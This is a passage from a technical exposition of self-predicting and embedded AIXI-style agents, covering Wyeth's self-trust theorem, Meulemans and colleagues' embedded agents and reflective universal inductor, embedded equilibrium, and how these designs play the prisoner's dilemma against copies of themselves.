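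An agent that predicts its own actions can also learn that outside influences corrupt them. Suppose a robot cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep entering these rooms because it plans as if it will behave properly. Wyeth's agent can learn from its history that entering them tends to lead to bad actions, but it does not compensate for tampering with its current action. For example, if something always swaps left and right, the agent still selects left when it wants to go left.

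### The self-trust theorem

An agent that looks only one step ahead acts as well as one that plans further ahead if J predicts both the environment and the agent's own policy exactly, even after actions the agent never takes. In that case, no single change of action improves the expected reward, so no finite series of changes does either.

Wyeth proposed a theorem for agents whose predictions are only nearly right. Its self-trust assumption is that J gives every record at least 1 − δ times its probability under the true environment and the agent's own policy. Wyeth claimed that, for a deterministic environment and any ε > 0, a small enough δ brings the agent within ε of Bayes-optimal planning. But the proof fails because J may underestimate the value of actions that the agent does not take. Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken and doubts that it is true as stated.

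The two-islands example shows the difficulty. Suppose J gives weight 0.99 to the true environment paired with the agent's own policy, and 0.01 to the same environment paired with an agent that jumps and sinks.

- Suppose the agent's program stays. The true hypothesis then gives jumping a probability of 0, so conditioning on a jump rules it out and leaves only the hypothesis in which the agent sinks. Jumping seems to be worth 0.05 and staying 0.5, so the program does stay.
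- Suppose the program jumps and swims. Conditioning on a jump now leaves the true hypothesis at 0.99, so jumping is worth 0.05 + 0.9 · 0.99, or about 0.94. The program does jump.

Both solutions are self-consistent, and raising the weight from 0.99 to 0.999999 does not remove the bad one. The reflective oracle determines which one occurs. Wyeth thinks a "cooperative" oracle, chosen to favour good solutions, might repair the theorem.

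### Agents that belong to the world they predict

Meulemans and colleagues use the term "universe" for a hypothesis about the whole record, because it describes the agent along with everything around it. Their embedded agent has a mixture over universes and updates it on both actions and percepts. In its main form, the agent plans over all future steps using forecasts conditional on its actions, as joint AIXI does. Other versions plan only k steps ahead and then rely on the mixture's forecast of their own behaviour.

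The agent's action is informative when its prior links its own policy to the rest of the universe. Meulemans and colleagues measure this link by the logarithm of

w(universe) / [w(policy) · w(environment)],

where w(policy) and w(environment) are the total weights of all universes that contain that policy or that environment. Suppose the agent is sure that its opponent is a copy, and considers "both cooperate" and "both defect" equally likely. Each universe has a weight of 1/2, and so does each policy and each environment. The ratio is 2, so the link is worth one bit. If the ratio is 1 for every universe, the agent behaves just like one with separate mixtures.

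They argue that a preference for short descriptions creates such links. A universe with two copies of a 1,000-bit program takes little more than 1,000 bits to describe, while a universe with two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. They also prove that a Solomonoff prior over universes always contains some link between the agent and its environment.

In their example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two such agents count only the current round's reward. They give some prior weight to universes in which both players follow the same policy, and the rest to universes in which the two policies are unrelated. The agents break ties in a fixed way, so their moves always match. They eventually cooperate permanently if the prior weight of the same-policy universes is above the same threshold that reflective AIXI has for the hypothesis that the other player repeats its move. The embedded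 agent can cooperate without this false hypothesis because it treats its own cooperation as evidence that it lives in a universe where both players cooperate. It correctly believes that the players move independently within each universe.

### Embedded equilibrium

A set of policies and beliefs is a subjective embedded equilibrium if each policy is best according to the agent's own conditional forecasts and those forecasts agree with actual play. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents approach such an equilibrium in repeated games with known rewards, provided that each agent's mixture dominates the true universe and gives every finite history a positive probability.

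If all the agents use the same mixture, their play also approaches that of an embedded equilibrium, in which the agents share a rule for what to infer about the others from an unexpected move. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rule could come from a model in which both players defect with probability s and both cooperate with probability 1 − s. However small s is, learning that one player has defected implies that the other has too. The rule keeps this inference in the limit as s goes to zero, even though defection no longer occurs. Mutual cooperation is then an embedded equilibrium, because each player predicts that if it defects, the other does too. It is not a Nash equilibrium, which requires holding the other players' policies fixed when one player deviates.

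### The reflective universal inductor

These results require a class of universes that contains the agents themselves. Meulemans and colleagues obtain one from a reflective oracle, and also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. A reflective oracle answers questions about individual programs, while the inductor's oracle answers questions only about one universal mixture ρ, such as whether ρ assigns a probability above p to the next bit being 1. The programs in the mixture may call the same oracle, so each can use the forecasts of the mixture that contains it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent oracle of this kind exists.

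The two constructions treat stuck programs differently. Suppose a mixture gives equal weight to two programs, one that prints only 1s and another that gets stuck immediately. The inductor removes all weight from the stuck program as soon as the first 1 appears, as ordinary Solomonoff induction would. A reflective oracle might complete the stuck program into a fair coin, which would still have a weight of 1/3 after the first 1. The error bounds hold in both cases, but the inductor's forecasts contain no arbitrary completions.

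The inductor has two drawbacks. All agents that use it share the prior built into ρ, whereas a reflective oracle supports agents with different priors. A program must also set a limit on its oracle calls per output bit before making the first call, so an agent can plan only a finite number of steps ahead. Agents still approach a subjective equilibrium if they extend this horizon without limit and calculate ever more accurately, and this result does not require Self-AIXI's unproved condition.

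### Each design against a copy

Self-AIXI and reflective AIXI both defect in a single round against a known copy because neither agent's forecast of the copy's current move depends on its own move.

An agent with a joint predictor may cooperate, but knowing that its opponent is a copy does not guarantee that it will. A small model, worked here from the definitions, shows why. In this model, the predictor gives a weight of 0.99 to "both players run my program", and 0.005 each to "both always cooperate" and "both always defect". The program cooperates with probability q, and each run randomizes independently.

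- If q is 1, defecting would rule out the first hypothesis and leave "both always defect". Cooperating is then worth 0.7 and defecting 0.3, so the program cooperates, as assumed.
- If q is 1/2, neither action tells the agent much. It expects the copy to cooperate about half the time in both cases, so defecting is worth about 0.29 more. The program would defect, which contradicts the assumption.
- If q is 0, cooperating would leave only "both always cooperate", so the program would cooperate, another contradiction.

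The two actions tie when q is about 0.007 or 0.993, and the oracle can randomise between them. The consistent values of q are therefore 1, 0.993 and 0.007. One reflective oracle makes the copies cooperate, and another makes them defect more than 99 per cent of the time. Wyeth suggests choosing a cooperative oracle for such games.

The last column of the table assumes that the agents count only the current round's reward.

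| Agent | What a considered move changes | One round against a known copy | Many rounds, without knowing the opponent is a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective AIXI | nothing in its beliefs | defects | may cooperate if "repeats my move" has enough weight |
| Self-AIXI | the forecast of its own later moves | defects | as reflective AIXI, but defects if it explores at random |
| Wyeth's agent | the weights of all hypotheses | depends on its other hypotheses and the oracle | not yet studied |
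| Embedded agent of Meulemans and colleagues | the weights of all universes | depends on its other hypotheses and the oracle | cooperates if universes with matching policies have enough weight |

Random exploration makes Self-AIXI defect. Exploration sometimes makes the copies' moves differ (in about one round in a hundred if τ = 0.01), which refutes the hypothesis that the other copy always repeats the agent's own move.

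### Objections to treating one's action as evidence

Causal decision theorists object that the agent's choice is evidence of what its copy will choose but does not change the copy's choice. Meulemans and colleagues reply that an agent can expect its copy to make the same choice it does, and that both then do better by cooperating.

This cooperation also depends on forecasts that the agents rarely test. Suppose the two copies sometimes move at random, independently of each other, so that both actions keep occurring. By the convergence theorem, the joint predictor's forecasts after each action then approach the truth, which is that the copy's move in a given round does not depend on the agent's. The agent's move is then no longer evidence about the copy's, so the agent defects whenever it is not exploring. Evidential cooperation between copies can last only if the probability of defection tends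 to zero. The random exploration that fixes Self-AIXI's lack of self-trust would therefore end this cooperation.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a related problem. An agent that reads its own source code may become certain of what it will do, and then has to evaluate actions it knows it will not take. A reflective predictor gives every finite record a positive probability, so the calculation never divides by zero. But when an action's probability is close to zero, its estimated value comes from the unlikely hypotheses under which the agent might still take it, as when the islander expects to sink. Wyeth leaves open how the agent behaves when learning makes some actions this unlikely.
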